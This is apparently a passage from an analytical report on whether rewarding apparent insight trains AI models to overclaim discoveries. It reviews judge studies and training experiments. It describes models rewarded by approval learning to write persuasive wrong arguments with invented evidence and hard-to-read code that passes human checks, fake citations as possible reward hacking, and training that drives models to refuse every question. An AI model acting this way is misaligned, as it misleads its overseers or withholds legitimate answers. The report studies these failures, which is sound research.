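| | Sound and new | True approvals | False approvals | Total approvals | Share that are real |
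|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 40 | 95 | 135 | 30% |
| More persuasive writing | 50 | 40 | 190 | 230 | 17% |
| Twice the discoveries | 100 | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47% |

Doubling the number of discoveries gains 35 approvals, while better writing gains 95. Turning a bad result into a good one raises its chance of approval by 70 percentage points and rewriting it adds only 10, but a new writing style improves the odds of all 950 bad results at once. Such a style is probably also far easier to learn than how to make discoveries. Training on approval can therefore teach mainly persuasion, even though the judge strongly prefers real discoveries.

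This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the example, the judge's approval at first raises the probability that a result is a real discovery from 5% to 30%, but after training, approval raises that probability only to 17%.

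The argument's weak point is its assumption that training raises the false-approval rate from 10% to 20%. Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and the arithmetic does not guarantee that rise. Judges might grow suspicious of polished prose, and clearer writing might help them recognise good results they would otherwise have rejected. DeVilling proposes training raters to penalise unjustified assertions, which would lower the false-approval rate if raters could spot such assertions.

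Some evidence suggests that real judges have the weakness the example requires. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a survey, reports that reward models inherit a preference for confident answers from human raters, and that LLM judges often accept fluent errors. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) deliberately built a preference model that judged answers by signs alone. It was trained on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works exist. It preferred answers from post-trained models 86% of the time, because those answers contained more citations.

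When asked for sources, the same models also invented citations far more often than models that had only been pretrained. Naboulsi concludes that this is reward hacking "possibly, but not proven", because the models may have been following an instruction to supply citations. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training, which Naboulsi didn't do.

### Why the best-looking result disappoints

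Choosing the results with the highest scores exaggerates how good they are, even if nobody trains on the scores. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described this in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten research ideas are equally good and each deserves 5 points. A judge scores them with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1 point and are as likely to be too low as too high. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the ten will average about 6.5, because it belongs to the idea the judge overrated most. With 1,000 ideas, the highest will average about 8.2.

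Real ideas differ in quality, and if the judge is equally reliable about all of them, the one with the top score is still the best choice, but its score should not be reported at face value. Smith and Winkler recommend moving each score towards the value expected beforehand, and moving it further when the judge is less reliable. If the quality of ideas varies as much as the judge's errors do, each score should move halfway to the average, so with an average of 5, a score of 8.2 becomes 6.6.

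The curse gets worse when some ideas are harder to judge than others. Suppose 1,000 ideas are equally good, but the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point for 900 of them and 2 points for the other 100. About eight ideas will score at least 3 points too high, and about seven of those will come from the 100 that are harder to judge. A company that posts only its most impressive results would likewise tend to pick them from the areas its reviewers understand least.

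This can happen to honest people with nothing to gain, so it fits the plain-error explanation. A company that knows about the effect and doesn't correct for it can also overclaim without writing a false sentence. The correction works only while the judge's errors are random. Once a system has learned which phrases the judge overrates, bad results all get inflated scores for the same reason, and moving those scores towards the expected value won't reveal which results are bad.

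### Rewards for surprise and for learning

Some researchers have tried to reward discovery without asking a judge. A simple way is to reward a program whenever it fails to predict what happens next. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) found that programs with no other reward learned to make progress in many video games, where an unpredicted event often means a new place or a new opponent. The researchers then put a television in a virtual maze and let the program change the channel, which brought up a random picture. The program learned to reach the goal of the maze much more slowly, because it could always earn a reward by changing the channel.

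Random noise never stops being surprising. If a program tries to predict tosses of a fair coin, the millionth toss is as surprising as the first. A program rewarded for surprise is therefore rewarded for watching something it can't learn anything from.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward that avoids this, which he calls compression progress and sets out in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). The program stores its past observations in as few bits as it can, and earns a reward when learning lets it store them in fewer:

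$$r=L_{\text{before}}-L_{\text{after}},$$

where L is the number of bits it needs for the same observations before and after it learns. Suppose that a program has recorded 1,000 digits that alternate between 0 and 1. At first it needs 1,000 bits. Once it notices the pattern, it may need only 50 bits to record "01, repeated 500 times", so it earns 950. Looking again earns nothing, because it has nothing left to learn. A record of 1,000 coin tosses takes about 1,000 bits however long the program studies it, so noise earns nothing either.

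To avoid the television, the program has to go back over old records to measure its progress. It will still miss patterns that its method can't express, because no program can find the shortest description of every possible set of data.

More seriously, the reward measures what is new to the program. A program that works out Pythagoras's theorem for itself gets the same reward as it would if nobody had ever known the theorem. The formula also treats all saved bits alike, so a program that can generate its own data can earn rewards indefinitely by setting itself trivial puzzles and solving them.

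Like the television, false scientific claims are surprising. The standard measure of surprise is log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability a judge gave the claim beforehand. A claim the judge thought 50% likely has 1 bit of surprise, and one thought 1% likely has about 6.6. If the judge is well calibrated, 99 out of 100 claims thought 1% likely are false. A judge who rewards surprise without checking the claims will therefore give the largest rewards to claims that are almost always false.

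If the judge pays only for claims that prove true, the average reward becomes

$$q\,\log_2\frac{1}{q},$$

which is 0.5 for the 50% claim and about 0.07 for the 1% claim. Wild claims no longer pay better than plausible ones, but somebody now has to find out which claims are true.

### What a machine check leaves open

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can do much of that work. Among the judge's 1,000 candidates, 700 of the 950 bad ones might have faulty proofs, while the other 250 have correct proofs of results that are already known, are trivial or don't answer the intended question. If Lean rejects all 700 and the judge approves 10% of the 250 as before, the false approvals fall from 95 to 25, and the share of approved results that are real discoveries rises from 30% to 62%.

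If persuasive writing then doubles the false-approval rate to 20%, that share drops to 44%. This is still better than the judge did without Lean, even before training. But overselling is still rewarded, though now only in the parts of a claim that Lean can't check.

Developers could also try to automate the novelty check by rewarding a system only when a literature search finds no earlier version of its result. The search would sometimes miss one, as mathematicians did with many of the Erdős problems. Training would then reward both new results and old ones that are hard to find. Announcing one of these old results as new would be especially embarrassing, because the company's own search would seem to have confirmed its novelty.

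It is easier to ensure that rewarded results are important if somebody chooses the questions beforehand, as Thomas Bloom did for FrontierMath Erdős. But such a reward covers only questions people have already thought of asking. It would not reward new concepts or theories that no one had requested, which are among the things people most often mean by insight.

### Whether exposure deters overclaims

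False claims have consequences outside examinations. Kalai and colleagues remark that a person who makes up birthdays will soon be embarrassed. Embarrassment acts like the penalty in the guessing example, so a claimant who faces the same audience repeatedly might learn restraint even if no single test requires it. This is a good objection to the simple argument for overclaiming, which assumes that the claimant never faces the same audience again.

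However, people can only punish the errors they find. Suppose that a claim earns 1 point if it stands and costs 9 if somebody refutes it, and that outsiders refute a share e of false claims and no true ones. The average score from claiming is then

$$1-10\,e\,(1-p).$$

If outsiders catch every false claim, making a claim has a positive expected reward only above 90% confidence, as before. If they catch half, the threshold drops to 80%. If they catch one in ten, it drops to zero, and the ninefold penalty has no effect. Exposure should therefore deter false claims most on famous problems, where many experts check the answer, and least on obscure ones.

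The penalty also has to affect whatever produced the claim. People at a company can remember a public embarrassment, at least for a while, but a language model doesn't ordinarily carry the memory of one from one user's conversation to the next. The embarrassment therefore changes the model's behaviour only if developers use the case in later training.

### When penalties produce silence

Penalties carry the opposite risk, because a system that gets no reward for discoveries does best by staying silent. In theory, the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose avoids this because it still rewards right answers. But *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that training with the same rule can drive a model towards refusing every question, including those it could answer correctly.

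The difference comes from how training works. The threshold calculation assumes a claimant that picks the better option for each question separately. Training instead adjusts a model in small steps, and a step that makes it more cautious about one question can make it more cautious about others. If answering everything would lose points on average, these steps lower the model's general willingness to answer. It should recover on the questions it can solve, but the push in that direction is proportional to

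$$a(1-a),$$

where a is the probability that the model answers. This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 tries. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore gets almost no push to start again. Developers often include a term in the training objective that holds a model close to its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues show that its pull back towards answering shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile the average reward climbs from below zero towards zero, so the developers' charts show steady improvement as the model falls silent.

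Research problems are hard enough that a system that answers all of them loses points. Aletheia gave technically correct answers to 9% of the Erdős problems it tried. A system with that success rate that claimed to have solved every problem would lose an average of 0.82 points per problem, even if the penalty for a wrong answer were only 1 point.

The proof also assumes that a model uses one limited signal of confidence to decide whether to answer across many questions. A model with a separate setting for each question would not collapse. Che and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't fully cover ordinary language models, though they observed the collapse in two. But *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in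 larger models. Some penalties and training methods therefore risk making models silent, but developers can probably avoid this.

Che and colleagues suggest making the model answer every question and state its confidence, and rewarding it for both accuracy and honest confidence. Users can then disregard any answer whose stated confidence is below a threshold they choose. The reward formula has to be chosen carefully. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that some rewards of this type give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose and report low confidence. This training also requires knowing which answers were right, and developers may not learn that a claim of novelty was wrong until somebody finds an earlier paper with the same result.

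## Experiments on the judges: what people and models reward in a research idea

The hypothetical judge in the previous section approved twice as many bad results once a system had learned to write persuasively. Researchers can test whether real judges are as easily swayed by changing how an idea is presented but not its content, or by having it judged again after someone has tried it. The studies so far cover ordinary people judging single sentences, specialists judging research proposals, and language models grading papers.

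### When a feeling of insight makes a sentence seem true

Psychologists call the sudden feeling of having understood something an Aha moment. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, tested whether people mistake this feeling for evidence. They gave 300 people statements with one scrambled word, such as "The Cocos Islands are part of idnionsea". Unscrambling "Indonesia" gives no evidence about who governs the islands, which belong to Australia.

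*Eureka moments have a "dark side"* (Warren, 2019) describes an experiment in which each participant saw 26 statements, half of them false. Each statement contained a scrambled word, which participants had 20 seconds to unscramble before the answer appeared. They then reported whether they had felt an Aha moment and rated how true the statement was. They gave higher ratings when they had solved the puzzle, whether the statement was true or false. The effect was largest, at about 0.63 standard deviations, when they also reported an Aha moment.

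Belief could have caused the Aha moment in this result, rather than the other way round, because someone who already believes a statement may guess the missing word sooner. *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022), a larger study by the same group, partly rules this out. It used claims that nobody can verify, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion", and randomly assigned participants to unscramble the last word or see the whole sentence. On a 12-point scale of truth, participants who unscrambled the word gave an average rating of 6.62, and the others gave 5.75. A second sample of 1,500 people showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

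The groups weren't fully comparable, however, because the researchers excluded people who solved no puzzles or felt no Aha moments. In the first sample, that left 443 people in the puzzle group and 807 in the other. In a further experiment with more similar conditions, the effect disappeared if participants solved the puzzle ten seconds before they saw the claim. Within the puzzle group, claims that came with an Aha moment scored only about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than claims that didn't. The effect therefore seems real but small and brief, and it has plenty of time to wear off when a referee spends a week on a proof.

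An Aha moment is often a good sign that an answer is right, but a weaker sign that an idea is creative. In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people two kinds of task. One had a single right answer, such as finding the word that goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake" ("cheese"). The other asked for creative uses of an object such as a brick. On the word puzzles, the strength of the feeling had an average correlation of 0.59 with being right, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. On the open-ended task, its correlation with the creativity scores of two independent raters was only 0.16, but participants trusted the feeling there too. For each extra point of insight they reported on a ten-point scale, they rated their own idea 0.27 points higher on average, while the raters scored it 0.08 points higher.

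McGuinness and colleagues also reanalysed diaries in which 45 physicists and 53 professional writers had recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks. Six months later, the writers had lowered their ratings of their Aha ideas from about 5.1 to 4.6 out of 7, while the physicists had raised theirs from 4.0 to 4.5. McGuinness and colleagues suggest this is because physicists more often work on problems with a definite answer, so they can test a hunch. The two professions differ in many other ways, and everyone was rating their own ideas, but the result fits the other evidence that a feeling of insight misleads people most when they have nothing to check it against.

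*Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* reports that experimenters can reliably produce Aha moments for wrong answers, although these feel weaker than those for right answers. None of these experiments used AI-written text, so they show that people are susceptible to false insights, but not that AI-written proofs or proposals produce them.

### Research ideas before and after somebody tried them

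Research proposals are closer to the claims at issue. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a team at Stanford recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Some wrote research ideas, and others scored those ideas and a language model's without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

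Many people read this as evidence that models were already better than researchers at coming up with ideas, the first step of science. The team itself warned that even experts find novelty hard to judge, and proposed testing the ideas by carrying them out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea. Of these ideas, 24 came from a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 came from people. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on average running the experiments and wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, then scored the papers.

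| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost between one and two points on every measure, while the human ideas fell only on the overall score. The difference between these changes was statistically significant on all four measures. Reviewers had overrated the AI ideas on paper more than the human ones.

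The human ideas scored higher after execution, but with so few projects the lead could easily be chance. It becomes significant on most measures if you count all 181 reviews as separate observations. But the four or five reviews of each paper aren't independent, because they reflect the same strengths and flaws, so Si and colleagues rightly treat this evidence as mixed.

The reviewers' comments suggest why the scores fell. Reviewers who saw only the proposals had to guess whether a method would work, and they often gave it the benefit of the doubt. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Another was excited that a proposal included an analysis with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced the native speakers with an automatic judge, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for that.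 To save time and money, researchers dropped planned human evaluations from six of the AI ideas, but from none of the human ideas. When Si and colleagues left out those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, so the dropped evaluations explain only a small part of the gap.

The optimizer's curse doesn't explain it well either, because chance, rather than a high score, decided which ideas the researchers carried out.

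The fall in novelty scores is harder to interpret, since a failed experiment doesn't make an idea less new. In the second round, the overall score correlated strongly with all the others, so some reviewers may have marked a disappointing paper down on every measure. The results for excitement and effectiveness are more convincing, because experiments directly test whether a method works. For the AI ideas, initial excitement had a moderate negative correlation with excitement after the experiments. A developer who had used the initial excitement scores as a reward would have trained the model in slightly the wrong direction.

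All the ideas were about new ways to prompt language models, and the model that wrote them dates from 2024. A newer model might do better in both rounds, or it might only write better proposals.

### What experts found when they looked for copying

A reviewer may call an idea novel only because they haven't seen it before. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research had copied something and to look for the source. The experts examined 50 documents. Thirty-six were new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of the Stanford team's system, four were proposals that team had published as examples, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system.

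The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (its method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that the document combined significant parts of two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors to ask whether they agreed. The replies confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The total is 18, or 36%, if it includes cases where Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the earlier authors. Only two documents scored 1. The 12 confirmed cases include two of the four examples the Stanford team had chosen to publish.

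Reviewers who scored ideas from essentially the same system without this warning had found them more novel than human ideas. The contrast suggests that they were rewarding unfamiliar wording or combinations rather than new methods. But Gupta and Pruthi didn't give their experts any human proposals. People who assume plagiarism and search for it will find some in human work too, and nobody knows whether these experts would have found it in 5% of human proposals or 30%. The researchers who confirmed the copying were also judging whether somebody had used their own work, so they weren't neutral. Separating the effect of the instruction from that of the documents would require giving the same mixture of human and AI proposals to two randomly chosen groups of experts and telling only one group to look for sources.

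Gupta and Pruthi's description of the Stanford system suggests another reason its ideas look good. The original version writes about 4,000 short ideas per topic and discards near-duplicates, which leaves roughly 200. A model then expands these into full proposals and compares them in pairs over five rounds. Human readers therefore see only the proposals that a language model ranked highest, judging by the text alone. The last step is an automatic search for earlier versions of the idea, which removes only about 1% of proposals. All the documents that the experts gave a 5 had passed a check of this kind.

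### What 6,749 scientists said they would pursue

The largest study of the question counts against a simple version of the thesis, that judges are dazzled by novelty. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted each paper's research question and background, leaving out the authors' own hypotheses, and 26 language models proposed hypotheses from that material. The researchers sent each paper's authors five AI hypotheses and asked them to rate each one's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and how much they would favour adopting it. 6,749 scientists supplied 25,139 sets of ratings.

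Bao and colleagues then estimated how a scientist's willingness to adopt an idea changed with the other three ratings. When they compared ideas rated by the same person, the result was approximately

$$\Delta A = 0.31\,\Delta P + 0.13\,\Delta F + 0.12\,\Delta N,$$

where ΔA is the difference in willingness to adopt, and ΔP, ΔF and ΔN are the differences in probability, feasibility and novelty. Suppose that one idea seems two points more novel than another but one point less likely to be true. Its advantage in novelty is worth 0.24 and its disadvantage in probability costs 0.31, so the scientist would slightly prefer the safer idea. Biologists and medical researchers put even more weight on probability than social scientists did.

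These scientists did value novelty, though less than half as much as the chance of being right. This is reassuring if you worry that experts will chase whatever sounds most surprising. However, the survey asked people about ideas they might work on themselves, and someone who risks a year on an idea has a strong reason to want it to be true. An editor, an investor or a company's press office risks much less time and might choose differently.

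The probability rating was also only an impression, because nobody tested the hypotheses. A false but plausible-sounding claim would score well in this survey. Experts may therefore be misled by plausibility rather than novelty, which is consistent with the Stanford reviewers' overestimates of how well untested methods would work.

Scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own hypotheses, even after Bao and colleagues controlled for the other ratings. They considered such ideas less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. This preference could be vanity, or it could be sensible, since the scientists had studied the question and may have had good evidence for their hypotheses. In either case, a system trained on these ratings would partly learn to tell scientists what they already think.

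Many scientists replied, but only about one for every 18 papers. Those who answered resembled those who didn't on every observable characteristic, but they may have differed in something the researchers couldn't observe, such as curiosity about AI.

### Why models and papers rarely report that nothing happened

The same study looked at null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect or no difference, for instance that a supplement doesn't improve memory. Scientists rarely proposed these, and every model did so even less often, including systems that could search the web. Bao and colleagues suggest that this is because journals publish few null results, so models rarely see them in training. Another possible explanation is that training rewarded more exciting claims, since a null result seldom looks like a discovery. Nobody has tested either explanation, but the first is simpler because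 it doesn't require any reward for apparent insight.

They then examined 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 and counted the abstracts with no null claim. Their share had been falling for years. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the share rose in both fields, and more steeply in medicine, where researchers use AI more.

Bao and colleagues' comparison shows that a trend changed after a certain date, but it can't establish their claim that language models "sharply raised" the share. Many other things changed in those years. Medical research was moving on from the pandemic, for example, and the mix of journals in the database may have shifted. One would expect the steeper rise in medicine if AI were the cause, but two fields are too few to show a pattern. The researchers' detector identifies papers that use AI as a method or study it as a topic,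 but it can miss authors who used a chatbot to write without saying so. The study therefore can't compare papers written with AI and papers written without it.

If ChatGPT did cause the change, scientists might be testing fewer null hypotheses, or they might be running the same studies and letting a chatbot cut the dull sentence from the abstract. A more convincing study would follow individual authors before and after they started using a language model, and compare them with similar authors who never did.

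### Language models as judges of novelty

Expert reviews are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model judge ideas instead. Bao and colleagues tested how well such judges agree with scientists, using 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, each pair rated by the same scientist. The best of three leading general-purpose reward models picked the hypothesis the scientist considered more novel 49% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the literature before answering was right 43% of the time. LLM judges generally did badly because they gave nearly everything a similar, fairly high rating.

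Human experts also disagree about quality. In reviews of papers submitted to 46 conferences, Bao and colleagues found that two reviewers comparing the same pair of papers preferred the same one only 61% of the time. Still, experts' tastes are partly predictable. A model that the researchers trained on the scientists' ratings picked the more novel hypothesis in 69% of pairs in biology and 64% in social science. With suitable training data, general reward models could therefore improve, at least at predicting what experts think.

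A judge that performs at chance doesn't necessarily reward the signs of insight. If its novelty scores were pure noise, training on them would push a model in no particular direction. The thesis holds only if judges consistently favour certain features, and research on how LLM judges respond to claims of novelty provides some evidence on whether they do.

*Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, October 2026) examined 99,245 journal articles that British universities had submitted to a national assessment in 2021. Kousha and Thelwall compiled 282 three-word phrases that signal a claim to novelty, such as "a novel approach", and found at least one in about 17% of the abstracts. ChatGPT had graded each article on the assessment's scale of one to four stars, using only its title and abstract. Articles with a novelty phrase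 in the abstract scored higher in all four broad subject groups, by between 0.08 and 0.11 stars.

The difference was mainly in originality. In health and life sciences, for instance, abstracts with such phrases scored 0.116 stars higher for originality and only 0.002 higher for rigour. This could be because ChatGPT believed authors' claims of novelty, or because authors tend to say their work is new when it is. Kousha and Thelwall note that their data can't separate the two explanations.

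Kousha and Thelwall compared ChatGPT's grades with those of human assessors. In 33 of 34 subject areas, abstracts with novelty phrases ranked higher by ChatGPT's grades than by the assessors'. But the assessors' scores for individual articles no longer exist, so Kousha and Thelwall had to use the average score of each article's department. ChatGPT would therefore seem to overrate an original article from a mediocre department even if the assessors had scored that article highly.

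Changing the wording while keeping the research the same gives a much clearer test, and Kousha and Thelwall summarise several small experiments that did this. In one, language models rewrote 120 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference to make their novelty claims sound more assertive or more cautious. Five LLM reviewers generally raised their scores for the assertive versions and lowered them for the cautious ones, though the effect varied between models. In another, AI reviewers gave 80 rejected papers higher scores when the abstract emphasised novelty or overclaimed. Merely rephrasing the abstract also raised scores, so part of the effect may come from a general preference for polished prose.

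These judges may also give less weight than people do to what specialists regard as novel. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites work showing that language models' reviews concentrate on technical validity and neglect novelty compared with expert reviews. Kousha and Thelwall describe a study of 139 grant proposals to the Austrian Science Fund in which the human panel tended to fund proposals that reviewers had rated more novel, but ChatGPT's choices didn't follow those ratings. Together, the studies suggest that the word "novel" can sway an LLM judge that has little ability to tell whether the work is new. But they used different models and papers, and nobody seems to have shown both effects in the same judge.

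One remedy is to search earlier papers instead of relying on a judge's impression. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested seven automatic novelty checks on 380 disguised versions of published papers and on 400 AI ideas that human researchers later developed. The checks that caught the most copies also tended to reject the most good ideas. The team's own check, which splits a proposal into separate claims and compares each with earlier papers, caught 97% of the copies and rejected 1.5% of the good ideas. But the source of each copy was always among the papers supplied with the test, typically about twenty, so finding it was much easier than finding a forgotten aside in a 1961 mathematics paper.

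### Which signs get too much credit

The best evidence about human experts is that they give an untested proposal too much credit for results it hasn't produced, and more so if a language model wrote it. It is less clear whether novelty language sways them, because Kousha and Thelwall's evidence concerns ChatGPT and the Stanford reviewers compared ideas that differed in substance as well as wording. The rewriting experiments are direct evidence that confident claims of novelty raise the scores LLM judges give, though mostly for machine-learning papers.

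None of these studies tested how mathematicians judge proofs, although most of the overclaims described earlier come from mathematics. A mathematician who reads a proof can check much of it, and may be harder to impress than someone reading a plan for an experiment. The studies also didn't test the people whose choices supply the data for RLHF, who often know less about a subject than the specialists who were tested. Researchers could test both groups by collecting some new theorems and some old but obscure ones, writing up each theorem once in plain language and once in language that presents it as a discovery, and randomly assigning readers to one version. If the second version made readers more likely to call the old theorems new, those readers would have the weakness that the thesis requires.

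## Training experiments: how the reward changes what models claim

Even if judges reward the signs of a discovery, training might not teach a model to exploit that. To find out, researchers have to change a model's reward and see whether its claims change. The available experiments mostly use small models, and they mostly ask questions with known answers so that researchers can tell which claims were justified.

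### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. Other researchers had already made models misleading with prompts or rewards designed to do so. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether models also become misleading when no one intends it.

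In one task, Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it in two separate experiments, one using a reward model that imitated people who had judged similar arguments, and the other using a reward model that imitated users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. Afterwards, 35 hired readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them.

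In the other task, a model of the same size wrote computer programs. A pilot study had found that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so the model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own.

| What the reward imitated | Change in share of outputs people approved | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
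|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Simple program tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three experiments, but false approvals rose by between 50% and 62%, compared with a doubling in the theoretical example of the persuasive system. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise.

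The outputs suggest how this happened. Llama 2 invented evidence even before training, but the evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its false statistics more believable. The programming model started writing tangled code that the students struggled to read, so they relied on their own tests. One such program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easier to find.

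Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on the true answers instead of imitated approval. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This comparison strongly supports the training explanation because the models differed only in their rewards.

The researchers also tried to detect the misleading answers using the models' internal activity, but their detector did little better than chance. The same kind of detector had been nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs.

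### The flaws in that experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. Their critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reports that the training program cut off the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), after about 480. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified 86 to 88% of the shortened examples as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward models received no passage at all during training, so they couldn't check whether an answer was right. When the critics reran the experiment, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

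They then repaired the Chatbot Arena version by giving both models the full passages, switching to the newer Llama 3.1, and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

The critics' follow-up doesn't support their conclusion that the missing text entirely explains why the original model's reward rose while its accuracy slipped. When they removed the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell, so the newer model or the added reasoning must have mattered too. They also didn't repeat the study with human readers, so the repaired model's remaining errors could still be more persuasive than before. Nor did they retrain the programming model, although the code had cut off about a third of its prompts.

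Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had restricted the information intentionally, because real evaluators can't read everything either. But their paper doesn't mention the restriction, and a developer would normally give a model the passage it is being asked about. The critics are right that the experiment is poor evidence about ordinary RLHF.

The original experiment may be better evidence about research claims than the repaired version. A model that tries to prove an open problem often can't find a proof, and a judge who can't follow the attempt can't tell whether it succeeded. The original experiment accidentally created the same situation, and the model learned to persuade. In the repaired version, the model could find the right answer and the reward model could recognise it, and training improved accuracy. The risk of training a model to persuade therefore seems greatest when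 neither the model nor its judge can identify the right answer.

### A judge that usually knows the answer

Training on a judge's opinion can work well if the judge is good. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a judge built by their own company, FuturixAI. Without seeing the answer key, the judge estimates the probability that a solution is right, and that probability becomes the reward. They used it to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, on mathematics problems.

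Accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards added less than one percentage point. The researchers found no sign of reward hacking. But they trained for only 100 steps and measured accuracy rather than how the model described its work.

But the judge was about 15 times as large as the model it trained, and the researchers had corrected its confidence using 1,024 marked solutions. The judge still became overconfident when they trained the smaller model only on problems that model mostly failed. On average, it gave the model's solutions to these problems a 28% chance of being right, but only 17% were. A company training its most capable model on research problems has no larger model to use as a judge, and may have few marked solutions for correcting a judge's confidence.

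### What a right-or-wrong reward does to confidence

A verifiable reward doesn't depend on a judge's impression, but it can still change how confident a model sounds. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs for two-thirds of the questions, so uncertainty was often warranted.

One copy of the model earned 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Another copy also had to state its confidence, and its reward depended partly on a proper scoring rule. Such a rule scores a stated probability once the outcome is known, and people get the best average score by stating the probability they really believe.

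Some natural-looking rules fail this test. For example, a rule might set the penalty as the gap between stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. This rewards exaggeration. Someone who is 70% sure and says so gets a penalty of 0.3 if right and 0.7 if wrong, which averages 0.42. If the same person claims 100%, the penalty is 0 if right and 1 if wrong, which averages only 0.3.

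Squaring the gap solves the problem. If q is the stated confidence and p the true probability of being right, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the penalty is smallest when q equals p. This rule is called the Brier score. Damani and colleagues subtract it from the ordinary reward:

$$R=a-(q-a)^2,$$

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that gives a wrong answer with 95% confidence gets 0 − 0.95² ≈ −0.90. If it gives the same wrong answer with 20% confidence, it loses only 0.04. A right answer earns almost 1 point at 95% confidence, but only 0.36 at 20%, so the model can't protect itself by doubting everything.

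The reward also encourages correct answers. If the model honestly states its confidence p, its average reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

| Model | Accuracy on the training task | Calibration error on the training task | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
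| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, calculated after grouping answers by confidence. An error of 0.03 means the two differ by about three percentage points on average.

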